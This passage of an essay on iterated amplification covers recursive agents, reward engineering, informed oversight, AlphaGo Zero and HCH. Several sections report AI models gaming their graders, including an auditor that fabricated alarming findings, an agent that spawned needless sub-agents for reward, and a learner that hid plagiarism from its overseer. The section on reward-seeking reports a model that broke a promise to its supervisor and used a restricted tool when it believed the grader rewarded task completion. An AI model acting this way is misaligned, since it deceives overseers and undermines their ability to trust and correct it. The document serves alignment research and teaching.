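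They also tried the newer GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of reasoning problems with interdependent subproblems. Using the system at depth 1 raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints about how to decompose the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6%, and the system beat the plain model in every subject. The system could make sub-calls equally well with or without the hints, so much of the improvement came from a good way of dividing the problem, which Christiano's schemes leave to the agents.

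### Does deeper recursion help?

In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), Wang repeated some of these experiments with two open models and found that a second level made performance worse. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.0% alone, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. On a simple search task, DeepSeek alone always found the answer and took 3.6 seconds on average. At depth 2, it found the answer 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. In one case, the system was supposed to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

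Wang used only 20 samples per condition and ran each condition once. The improvement from 0.0% also looks larger than it was. Wang inspected a run in which DeepSeek alone had scored zero and saw that the model had found the answers but had written long explanations instead of using the required format.

Wang did not train these models to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of four billion parameters to do so, using the same policy for every agent in the tree. They used reinforcement learning to reward each agent for completing its own task and, optionally, for the share of its sub-agents that succeeded. When they rewarded the number of successful sub-agents instead of the share, the policy learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks.

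One test involves crafting items from parts that may themselves need crafting. After training only on tasks of medium difficulty, the recursive agent solved 88% of the hard ones, compared with 20% for a single agent that had enough context for the whole task. Training allowed at most six levels of delegation, but the agent used up to ten in later tests. It was also 2.5 times faster on hard tasks that both agents solved, because most of its sub-agents ran in parallel.

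On questions that require a chain of web searches, Gandhi and colleagues raised the success rate from 24% to 40%, but the recursive agent took 18 times as long as the baseline on questions that both solved. Each search depended on the previous result, so only 1.6% of the sub-agents ran in parallel. The experiments mostly use tasks whose parts resemble smaller versions of the whole, so they give weaker evidence about jobs that combine very different kinds of work.

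Theory gives a reason to want deep trees. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that if each call can read a context of length S, where S is at least the length of the input, recursion can solve any problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in S. Shallow recursion does no better than a single model that keeps summarising its own notes. Like Hubinger's EXP result for HCH, the theorem doesn't show that training would find the right decomposition, and the tree may have to be exponentially deep.

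Hiding most of the problem from each agent, as meta-execution does, can also help a model learn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained models on the same worked solutions, showing some the full text and others only the current subproblem. On problems like those in the training data, the models shown the full text caught up with the others once they had enough examples. On somewhat longer problems, their accuracy collapsed, while the models shown only the subproblem stayed accurate. Models that see the full text can learn shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in training.

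### How current methods compare with the schemes

Researchers were improving models in these ways before recursive agents became common. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 survey, covers programs that pass information between copies of a model and methods for choosing among candidate answers, among other techniques. These techniques typically improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would, although some required up to about 100 times more computation to run the model. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) treats recursion as a third way to use more computation at run time, besides longer reasoning and wider sampling.

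Longer reasoning loosely resembles preprocessing, since the model writes notes before it answers and uses them as the leader uses the hint. But a single agent writes the notes and the answer in one sequence and can see all of it, whereas the leader sees only the finished hint. Developers also train models to reason at length, so one could equally count the reasoning as part of A.

Like tree search in Go, repeated sampling with selection counts as amplification. But it doesn't closely match any of the four schemes, because the attempts don't divide the problem or share information. A leader could still use it within a scheme, for instance by asking several agents the same question and taking the majority answer.

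Teams of agents closely match the scheme where a leader asks questions. In coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a main agent can give tasks to sub-agents that start with a fresh context. Gandhi and colleagues compare such systems and list both tools, and the agent teams of Kimi K2.5, as having only one level of delegation.

Some newer systems combine this with programs. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), a parent agent writes a script that launches many full agents, each with its own tools and access to files. Using GPT-5, this design scored 81.36% on a test of reasoning over long texts, compared with 71.75% for Codex. It comes closer to universal amplification because the agents can use files as external memory and the parent can start them from code.

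Recursive Language Models match universal amplification most closely. The prompt is stored in external memory, the model runs programs against it, and a program can produce the final answer. At depth 1 the sub-models can't make further calls, so a full match requires greater depth. Even then, a sub-call returns a result and ends, whereas Christiano's agents persist and can pass each other pointers to an agent that remembers something useful. The design is further from meta-execution, because the main model sees a record of all its own code and the sub-models read raw passages of the prompt.

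These methods also leave out the people in Christiano's definition. In the experiments above, a benchmark score decides whether A⁺ is better than A.

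## How does reward engineering work with amplification?

An amplified policy may take a day to do what its starting policy did in a second, so people can't just keep amplifying it. In Christiano's plan, the slow policy evaluates the output of a fast learner. After training, the learner takes little compute to run and becomes the starting policy for the next round.

### The training loop

Christiano's procedure goes as follows:

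1. Start with A₀ = ∅, the policy that does nothing.
2. Amplify A₀ to get A₀⁺. Since ∅ is no help, A₀⁺ is whatever people can do in the time allowed.
3. Use A₀⁺ to define a reward function, and train a fast policy A₁ on it until A₁ is better than A₀.
4. Amplify A₁ to get A₁⁺, which is people working with A₁'s help.
5. Use A₁⁺ to define the reward for A₂, and repeat.

The training step, which researchers now usually call distillation, doesn't have to involve a reward. In the salt-and-sugar example, the amplified policy reaches its answer after three calls to A. In imitative amplification, A₁ learns to give the same answer directly. In approval-based amplification, A₁ proposes its own answer, and a person with access to A scores it. The judge can also be a hand-coded algorithm, as in OpenAI's 2018 experiments, although Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include human feedback.

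A learner that only copies the amplified policy can at best match it, while one trained on a score may find answers that the amplified policy would rate highly but would not have produced. The formal definition of reachability doesn't count such gains, because it requires A⁺ to be at least as good as the next policy. But training on a score also favours answers that exploit flaws in the judge, and a judge of open-ended answers can have many kinds of flaw. Copying avoids much of this problem, though inexact copying has its own risks.

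Both versions take far less computation than a deep tree of questions. If each answer uses ten sub-questions and training is perfect, every round adds one level to the tree that a single call can replace. If the first policy can already answer simple questions, one call to A₅ has the same effect as a depth-5 tree of 111,111 calls, although each training example in any round takes only 11 calls.

The saving appears only over many questions, because training needs many examples. With 10,000 examples per round, five rounds take 550,000 calls, about as many as five full trees, and the training takes further computation. Imperfect training also loses something each round, and these losses can accumulate.

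Scoring can take more calls than copying because reinforcement learning usually makes many attempts at each task. To reduce this number, Christiano proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives a true reward for only some of its attempts. If the amplified policy scores one attempt in a hundred, the average is 0.11 calls per attempt.

### The reward engineering problem

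Step 3 assumes that people can turn A₀⁺ into a suitable reward function. Christiano treats this as a separate problem and, following Daniel Dewey, calls it reward engineering. A learner acts in an environment, producing a transcript τ of the episode. An evaluation assigns τ a reward r between 0 and 1, and training pushes the learner towards higher reward. The designer can consult another agent, H, which is smarter than the learner and makes good decisions. The problem is to design the evaluation so that the learner's best strategy is to make good decisions too.

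In the training loop, H is the amplified policy Aₙ⁺ and the learner is Aₙ₊₁. (Descriptions of amplification itself usually use H for the human who takes part.) Learning from a smarter agent that makes good decisions avoids one difficulty of learning from people, which is that a program can't separate their mistakes from their aims. Christiano considers three approaches, all of which still have problems.

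In direct supervision, H looks at the transcript and estimates how good the behaviour was. Suppose that the learner has to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with some modifications. The learner needs to look at only one picture, but H would have to compare the drawing with every picture the learner might have copied. If there are a million of these, H can miss the copying even if H is much smarter than the learner.

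Direct supervision works if H is better informed than the learner about what is good. The learner then can't predict which actions H will overrate, so it maximises its expected score by choosing the action it expects to be best. This condition fails in the copied picture example because the computation that produced the picture gives the learner evidence that H lacks.

H can also compare two behaviours instead of scoring one on its own. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to question other models and discover behaviours that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. They first tried two rewards that scored one investigation at a time, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the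 same target was harder to exploit, although the researchers also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms low. The best version scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Comparison doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, because H still has to notice if both of the learner's pictures are copies.

The second approach is imitation learning, with H as the expert to copy. Suppose that H stacks blocks quickly and its tower stays standing 99% of the time, while the learner's tower always falls if it stacks quickly. The learner should stack slowly, but it is likely to stack quickly and fail, because 1% of H's transcripts look like that and H never stacks slowly.

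H could simplify its behaviour so that the learner can copy it, but this may be harder than the task itself, because H has to understand what the learner can do. Christiano proposed an approach called "meeting halfway". A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell H's behaviour from the learner's, and H uses the discriminator's output to act more like the learner. He thought it was far from clear that this could work.

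Copied pictures are a problem for imitation too. One way to train an imitator is to reward it for fooling a discriminator, and a copy will fool any discriminator that can't recognise copies. With direct supervision, H can at least examine how the learner made the picture. The discriminator can't have that information, because it would reveal who made the picture.

The third approach is inverse reinforcement learning, again with H as the expert. If H always builds a perfect tower quickly, its behaviour gives no evidence about which of two imperfect towers is better. The learner may have to choose between a tall tower and a stable one, a choice H has never faced. People could ask H, but the program would then need a model of how H's statements relate to its goals. Building that model is much more complex than fitting a reward function to behaviour.

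Christiano considered the form of the inferred function a bigger problem. A function that maps transcripts to rewards is in effect a direct supervisor, and a copied picture can fool it in the same way. The function could instead assign values to possible states of the world, which would include whether the picture is original. But that seems to require a learner that plans with an explicit model of the world, and he wasn't sure that the most effective systems would work this way. So he found direct supervision more promising than inverse reinforcement learning.

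### Informed oversight

Informed oversight means giving the overseer enough insight into how the learner chose an action to judge that action correctly. This is easy if, for example, the learner uses an attention mechanism to look at a painting while it draws, because H can check which painting it looked at. It is harder if the learner memorised the painting during training, because the information is spread through the network's weights and H has no simple record to consult.

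Christiano suggested also training the learner to explain its actions, for example by pointing out similarities between its picture and pictures in its training data. But a helpful explanation sometimes lowers the picture's score. A learner trained only to maximize that score would leave out that it copied, so training has to reward the explanation in some other way. Christiano thought this would need a new method.

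The difficulty of detecting plagiarism also arises in more serious cases, such as when a learner defends a computer system against attackers. H might see every bit that crosses the network and still not know which sequence will let an intruder in. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the similar case of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. It is easy to run the program and confirm that it solves cubes, but much harder to confirm that it does nothing else.

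Christiano replied that a smarter overseer with suitable insight into the learner's thinking should be able to detect the side effect. The insight might come from a second agent that shares the learner's weights and explains the learner's actions. He also said that if someone proved informed oversight impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

A cautious H could give a low score to every action it doesn't understand. This would limit the learner to H's level, which might be acceptable if later rounds of amplification recovered the lost capability. But some actions work because of regularities that are very hard to discover. A learner may pick these up over its whole training, while H evaluates each action without that experience. By the time amplification produces a judge that understands them, the learner may depend on regularities that are harder still. It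 is also unclear how much H should have to understand about an action before giving it a high score, because any action has some consequences that H doesn't understand.

Even an overseer that can read the learner's thoughts might miss some errors. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it could reinforce a line of thought that happens to trigger a mistake in H, even if the learner never thinks about H. As a proposed defence, the overseer inspects earlier versions of the learner, finds the last sound one, and retrains from there. If every version after the first bad one is also bad, a binary search through 1,000 versions takes about ten inspections. The defence assumes that training changes the learner gradually, and it leaves open what the overseer should look for.

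### Recursive reward modelling

Researchers at DeepMind proposed a related design in 2018. In ordinary reward modelling, a program learns a reward function from a user's feedback, and a policy then learns to maximise it. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. For tasks too complex for the user to evaluate, the researchers proposed first training other agents to help with the evaluation.

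Suppose a user wants a transit plan. One helper could forecast passenger numbers and another could check the budget. The user can judge these smaller jobs directly or with further helpers, and then use the results to judge the whole plan. The method depends on a task being easier to evaluate than to do, so that each new set of helpers lets the user supervise something harder.

Recursive reward modelling is very close to step 5 of Christiano's loop, where people judge A₂ with A₁'s help. Christiano considers it a form of iterated amplification, though he understood that the DeepMind group had arrived at it mostly independently. The group saw amplification as imitating an expert's reasoning, whereas in their own design the assisted person only has to evaluate. Recursive reward modelling therefore has the same problem with the copied picture. A helper that searches for similar pictures would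 make copying easier to catch, but only if the user knows to ask for one.

### AlphaGo Zero as the model case

Christiano's best example of the loop was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. He described it as a proof of concept in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), the day after DeepMind announced it.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network with two outputs, p and v. For any board position, p gives the probability of each possible move, and v predicts which player will win. The program chooses a move by running 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search. Each step uses p to follow a promising line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined. It then uses v to estimate how good that position is. Later steps explore the moves that lead to good positions more often. The move the search selects is usually much stronger than the one p would suggest alone.

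The program plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then shifts p towards the search's choices and v towards the actual winners. Improving p and v makes the next search stronger, which gives p a better target. In amplification terms, the network is A, the search produces A⁺, and the retraining is distillation.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program started from completely random play. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it had also overtaken Master, the version that had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie.

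AlphaGo Zero uses search throughout training, starting with the first random games. Christiano's account suggests that search begins only after training, because he wrote that the program uses it "once we have these two functions". The original AlphaGo learned from human games first and used tree search only in play, so it would have been a poor example of a network trained toward an improving target. Christiano also wrote that both functions come from supervised learning. DeepMind calls AlphaGo Zero's method reinforcement learning because its training data come entirely from self-play, although each update resembles supervised learning in that the network fits known targets.

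He also described the amplification step as tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins". In Go programs, a rollout is a fast, random game from the current position to the end. Silver and Hassabis write that AlphaGo Zero, unlike earlier versions, does not use rollouts. Its search relies on v instead. The program does play its training games to a result, and v is then trained to predict the winner, so the outcome is used in retraining, not during the search.

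These corrections leave the basic analogy intact. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) extends it by separating how well a Go program plays from whether it is trying to win. A program with a bad v could search effectively for positions that v overrates. AlphaGo Zero does this to some extent, but its search also explores what follows from those positions and corrects the estimates. AlexMennen concludes that search improves both capability and alignment, while retraining loses some of each because it only approximates the search. The process works as long as the next search restores what retraining lost.

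That condition might be hard to meet outside Go. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that safe retraining was the hardest part of the approach, and that restricting training to methods people can trust would make the system much less competitive. The commenter gave OpenAI a 10% chance of being able to build an aligned general AI this way in at most five times as long as an unrestricted one would take, and a 60% chance in at most a hundred times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he gave the basic strategy perhaps as high as a 50% chance of eventually being able to train benign, state-of-the-art agents. All three figures are personal guesses, made before anyone had tested the approach on capable systems.

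### A game of Go has a winner

In Go, the final position shows who won, even if both players choose moves at random, and v can learn from that. A tree of questions ends in an answer, but nothing in the tree shows whether that answer is right, so a misplaced digit in the solubility of salt would go unnoticed.

When a commenter raised this point, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter asked whether the questions are also grounded, since at some point a person has to answer without A's help. The reply was that this is true when people collect training data. But a simulated discussion between copies of A produces only more of A's opinions, unlike a simulated game of Go, which always produces a winner.

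Yudkowsky made a similar objection with an imaginary Go program. Suppose a recurrent neural network chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump to the internal state that the first would reach after 100 iterations, runs the original network from there for another 200, and trains a new network to jump to that result. They expect this to continue indefinitely, and the program to keep trying to win because the original network was trying to win. But Yudkowsky supposes that the original network can't become arbitrarily good by running longer, so compressing its steps only gets to its limit faster. The new networks have no outside loss function (a measure of error) to show whether they are playing better or worse, so their training depends entirely on the first network's evaluations.

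Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't see this as a strong objection because he expected people, even those who each have only a short time, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos might do well, but the proposal's simulated people would work for only a day, since researchers couldn't collect enough training examples if each took a month. As he understood it, the first agents would also be less intelligent than an average person.

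The example shows that improvement over a few steps doesn't guarantee improvement over many. It doesn't show that human reasoning has a low limit, because it concerns an imaginary Go network rather than people. Christiano offered to settle some of his disagreement with Yudkowsky by experiment, on tasks where they expected different results.

Go has a clear winner because its rules state exactly what counts as winning. Christiano proposed amplification for tasks where nobody can write such a rule, so adding a winner to the question-answering tree would not be a complete solution. He also warned that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A stronger search would find better ways to satisfy the stated goal, including ways that people would hate. He wanted to borrow AlphaGo Zero's method of repeated improvement, with "think longer" in place of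 tree search. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much code, those checks could provide a partial test of whether the loop is still improving.

### Do trained models follow their graders?

In Christiano's loop, people build A₁⁺ from A₁, a policy trained on a judge's rewards. A₁ might have learned to give good answers, or to give whatever answers it predicts the judge will reward. Both policies would get the same reward as long as the judge is right, but they may answer differently during amplification, when people ask A₁ sub-questions and nobody scores the replies.

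In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell such policies apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be the program that scores the model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor in use. Asking the model is unreliable because it may recognise the question as a test. The researchers instead changed its beliefs about what the grader rewards and observed what it did.

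They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer explicit loops. For the other, the preferences are reversed. If f is the use of comprehensions, G the grader and D the opposing party, the measure is

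gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D opposes it − rate of f when G opposes f and D prefers it.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The opposing preference is essential because, in preliminary tests with only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A shift towards comprehensions could then have been an attempt to serve the user.

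The researchers applied the test to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several stages of one training run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. So the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

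Coding style is harmless, but the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The model could behave honestly, but largely when it expected a reward for doing so.

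To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party every time. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, after another group had trained it to cheat on its tests. Its average gap had risen from 33 to 86 points. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits the other group's view that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

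The results apply only to the tasks tested, and some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents may have favoured the grader. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always increase reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

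This tendency isn't always visible in what a model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where the model never mentioned grading. In informed oversight, an overseer that reads only the learner's explanations would miss these cases.

Researchers have begun to work out when training favours reward-seeking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. If a behaviour appears in a share s of the attempts and has an average advantage Ā in reward, each batch raises its log-weight by about

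κη · s · Ā,

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. With equal advantages, a behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts initially gains ten times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A rare behaviour can still win if it earns enough extra reward or earns it in more situations.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking. In it, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose training is split equally among 100 environments, each with its own useful trick. Each trick earns reward in 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. With 1,000 environments, each trick's share falls to 0.1%, but the general strategy can still help everywhere. If the initial probability of reward-seeking is plotted against the diversity of training on logarithmic axes, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking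 dominates is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability can be offset by multiplying the diversity by some fixed factor.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues generalize this kind of argument into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They verified it on several training set-ups and models.

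The toy model's result about diversity matters for amplification because A₁ would probably need varied training to handle whatever sub-questions people ask it in the next round. Adding more kinds of questions might not remove reward-seeking, because a learner that correctly predicts the judge's preferences would score well on those too. The judge would need either some insight into why the learner gave its answer or a test, like the one on o3, that changes what the learner believes about the judge.

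## How could amplification define an AI system's goals?

Each round of the training loop gets its judge by amplifying the previous round's policy. The first round starts from ∅, a policy that does nothing, so every judgement ultimately comes from people. In an appendix on iterating amplification, Christiano considers what happens if people keep amplifying without any training. He argues that an amplification procedure then determines one particular policy, which could define what an AI system should do.

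### From ∅ to Ω

Let H now be the behaviour of a person with all the tools they have apart from A. An amplification procedure is then a simple computation, call it F, that can use H and A as subroutines:

A⁺ = F(H, A).

The first amplification puts ∅ in the place of A:

∅⁺ = F(H, ∅).

Since ∅ always returns nil, this computation gets all its help from H. The second amplification puts ∅⁺ in the place of A, and we can substitute the line above:

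∅⁺⁺ = F(H, ∅⁺) = F(H, F(H, ∅)).

The same substitution works at every later step, so any number of amplifications gives a computation made entirely of calls to H.

If each person asks three sub-questions, ∅⁺ takes one person, ∅⁺⁺ takes four, and the twentieth amplification takes about 1.7 billion. But the description hardly grows, because "apply F twenty times" is about as short as "apply F twice".

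Christiano writes that the sequence converges to a fixed point Ω under "some simple ergodicity assumptions", which he doesn't spell out. Roughly, a process is ergodic if its long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it started. Here, that means the answer at the top of a very deep tree should hardly depend on what is at the bottom. The limit then satisfies Ω = F(H, Ω), so amplifying Ω changes nothing.

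Some ways of answering questions break this assumption. For example, a person might pass every yes-or-no question to A and give the opposite answer, or "yes" if A returns nil. Successive amplifications of ∅ then alternate between "yes" and "no" and never converge. A fixed point still exists, because reversing the answers of a policy that says "yes" with probability one half leaves that probability unchanged. Christiano points out in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on an earlier version of the construction, that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point if answers can be random. The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated amplification finds one.

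The answers eventually stop changing if every sub-question is simpler than the question it helps answer. With ten levels of difficulty, this takes ten amplifications.

### A short definition that nobody can compute

Christiano describes Ω as very similar to HCH, which he had defined in January 2016, eight months before he posed the amplification problem. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym. Christiano thought HCH was his best precise specification of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

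He also notes that Ω is uncomputable. To see why, suppose someone wants to know whether a computer program will ever stop, and everyone in the tree follows the same rule. If the program has already stopped, they answer "yes". Otherwise they run it for one more step and ask A about its new state, using pointers if the state is too large to read. They pass on a "yes" and treat any other reply, including nil, as a "no".

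If the program stops after 50 steps, the first 50 amplifications of ∅ answer no and all later ones answer yes. If it never stops, they all answer no. The limit therefore gives the right answer for every program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can do this. In principle, people could run any one of the amplifications, but someone who gets a "no" from the fiftieth can't tell whether the fifty-first would also answer no.

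The same rule also has a bad solution. For example, a policy could say "yes" when asked whether a program that never stops will eventually stop, whichever state the program is in. Everyone who consults this policy repeats the "yes", so the answer is consistent but wrong. Starting from ∅ avoids this solution, but a system trained only to agree with its own amplification might reach it.

cousin_it, a commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that H doesn't determine HCH uniquely unless the chains of questions come to an end, and said that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out. In *Implementing our considered judgment* he had thought such an extreme case unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't give such an answer to those. He was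 more worried about partial versions that spread through related questions, and hoped people could catch them by examining their own reasoning in great detail.

### From answers to actions

A policy that answers questions can also choose actions. Christiano suggests taking a function J that gives the right answer to any question, and building a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and acts on the answer. Suppose the machine has to choose a site for a tram depot. People in the tree might ask who lives nearby, how loud the trams are at night and what the alternatives cost. The machine would take noise into account because the people answering care about it, so nobody has to write down a list of values.

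Since nobody can run Ω, a real system needs a substitute. Christiano defines HCHᴾ as a prediction algorithm P's guess at what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P only has to predict one person at a time, which is easier than predicting the output of the whole infinite tree. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learner A instead looks for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. HCHᴾ corresponds to the imitative version of the training loop, and max-HCHᴬ to the approval-based version. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm's abilities, but HCHᴾ probably couldn't.

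*Implementing our considered judgment* gives a procedure for the predictive version. In 99% of cases, the predictor predicts the person's answer. In the other 1%, a person spends a few days on a training question, consulting the predictor whenever they like, and their answer goes into the log the predictor learns from.

The choice of training questions matters. If they are random files, perhaps 99.999% of them are gibberish, and a predictor could answer all of those correctly while failing on every meaningful question. Christiano proposes that the predictor generate the training questions itself by guessing what people are likely to ask while answering other questions, so that it trains on the kind of question it will actually get.

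### Indirect normativity

Christiano had been working on this idea for some years. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this approach exact. He proposed putting a model of a person in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources and adopting the values it eventually decides on. He didn't consider this an adequate solution to AI control, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without obviously terrible consequences.

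Christiano later raised the basic concern that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about anything as abstract as the 2012 definition. He also had a smaller worry that the people in the definition, who live in circumstances very unlike ours, might reach conclusions that real people wouldn't. Amplification does better on both counts, at least at first, because ∅⁺ is an ordinary person doing a day's work and anyone can check what it produces. After twenty rounds, though, the whole arrangement is almost as strange as the 2012 one.

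*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a 2012 response, objected that Christiano had formalised how to hand the problem to simulated people but not how they would solve it. It favoured studying how humans make decisions, idealising that procedure by its own standards, and giving the result to an AI. The description of Christiano's approach is fair and also fits amplification. He delegated on purpose, because he thought that when a catastrophe threatens, researchers should work on avoiding it and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone with more time.

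Delegation still leaves the designer with choices to make. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that idealised reflection is ill-suited to provide a privileged standard of value, partly because it is circular and indeterminate. Ω is indeterminate in a simple way. As Rafael Harth observed in a comment on HCH, the definition has two parameters, the person and the time they get to think. Ω may recommend something else if Hugh is replaced with his sister, or a day with a week. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these versions, so choosing the person and the time limit involves a judgement about values.

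### Other ways of setting a goal

Suppose a planner keeps adding lanes to a congested road because she wrongly believes this will shorten journeys. The extra lanes soon fill up with new traffic. Four methods of learning a goal from her would produce different results.

With a learned reward, she rates proposed plans and a program learns to predict her ratings. It learns that she likes wide roads. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* lists other difficulties with human feedback. One is that feedback is expensive, so the program has to learn from relatively few ratings.

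Inverse reinforcement learning applied to behaviour would infer her values from the roads she has built. A program that treats her as nearly rational would again infer that she values lanes. Christiano notes that existing versions also couldn't learn from what people say, although speech and writing are the richest evidence about their preferences.

Christiano mentions a hybrid that applies inverse reinforcement learning to a person's steps of thought, which gives the program more information. Her notes might read "journeys are too slow, more lanes will help", which separates her aim from her belief about how to achieve it. But the program still has to decide which steps express her values and which are errors, and people's notes aren't always this clear.

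Amplification would give the planner a day and some assistants, and let her ask whether wider roads do shorten journeys. Nobody would need a theory of her mistakes, because she would correct them herself. But if she doesn't think to ask, Ω keeps widening roads too. Christiano identified two other uncertainties about such groups: whether the group pursues the same preferences as its members, and whether it gains more from cooperating than it loses to coordination overhead.

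*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback both assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. The definition of Ω doesn't need this assumption, because it specifies what to do in each case. People in the tree can weigh noise against cost differently in different places without fitting one formula. The assumption may return in training if the learner maximises a score from the amplified judge.

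### Does "better" presuppose "good"?

The circularity that rmoehn saw in obstructions also applies to the ordering ⪰. If people can say which of any two policies they are happier with, they already seem to know what good behaviour is, which leaves nothing for amplification to define.

The derivation of Ω uses only F, H and ∅, not ⪰, so anyone can specify Ω without comparing two policies, and the definition isn't circular. Showing that Ω is a good goal, or that each amplification is an improvement, does require the comparison. In a discussion of Christiano's plans, one participant in *ALBA* acknowledged that nobody has a definition of "better". The most anyone can do is judge that an amplification process ought to help.

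Such judgements are easy at first. People don't need a theory of good answers to prefer "sugar is about six times more soluble" to "I don't know". Later, A and A⁺ might recommend different tax reforms, each with a thousand pages of supporting answers. An unaided person can't tell which recommendation they should be happier with, and asking A⁺ to decide would mean trusting A⁺ before they have evaluated it.

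rmoehn suggested reading the definition differently. Amplify the policies in 𝓛 until they hit a ceiling, and let 𝓗 be whatever remains out of reach. This means nobody has to describe good behaviour in 𝓗, but Christiano defines "reachable" using ⪰ as well, so the repair is incomplete. The case for Ω has to rest on reasons to trust each step, because at some point people can no longer check the results.

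### What a day with a person may not reveal

However large the tree is, nobody in it works for more than a day, so Ω may have only a rough idea of what people value. Christiano relies on the same three aims as in the random-function example: avoid anything terrible, leave people in control and stay competitive. The third is subject to the other two, so the agent should fight to keep its influence only in ways that avoid disaster and leave people in charge. Similarly, according to an answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of later work at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, it would be enough if AI gave people the time and safety to work out what they want and kept their options open meanwhile.

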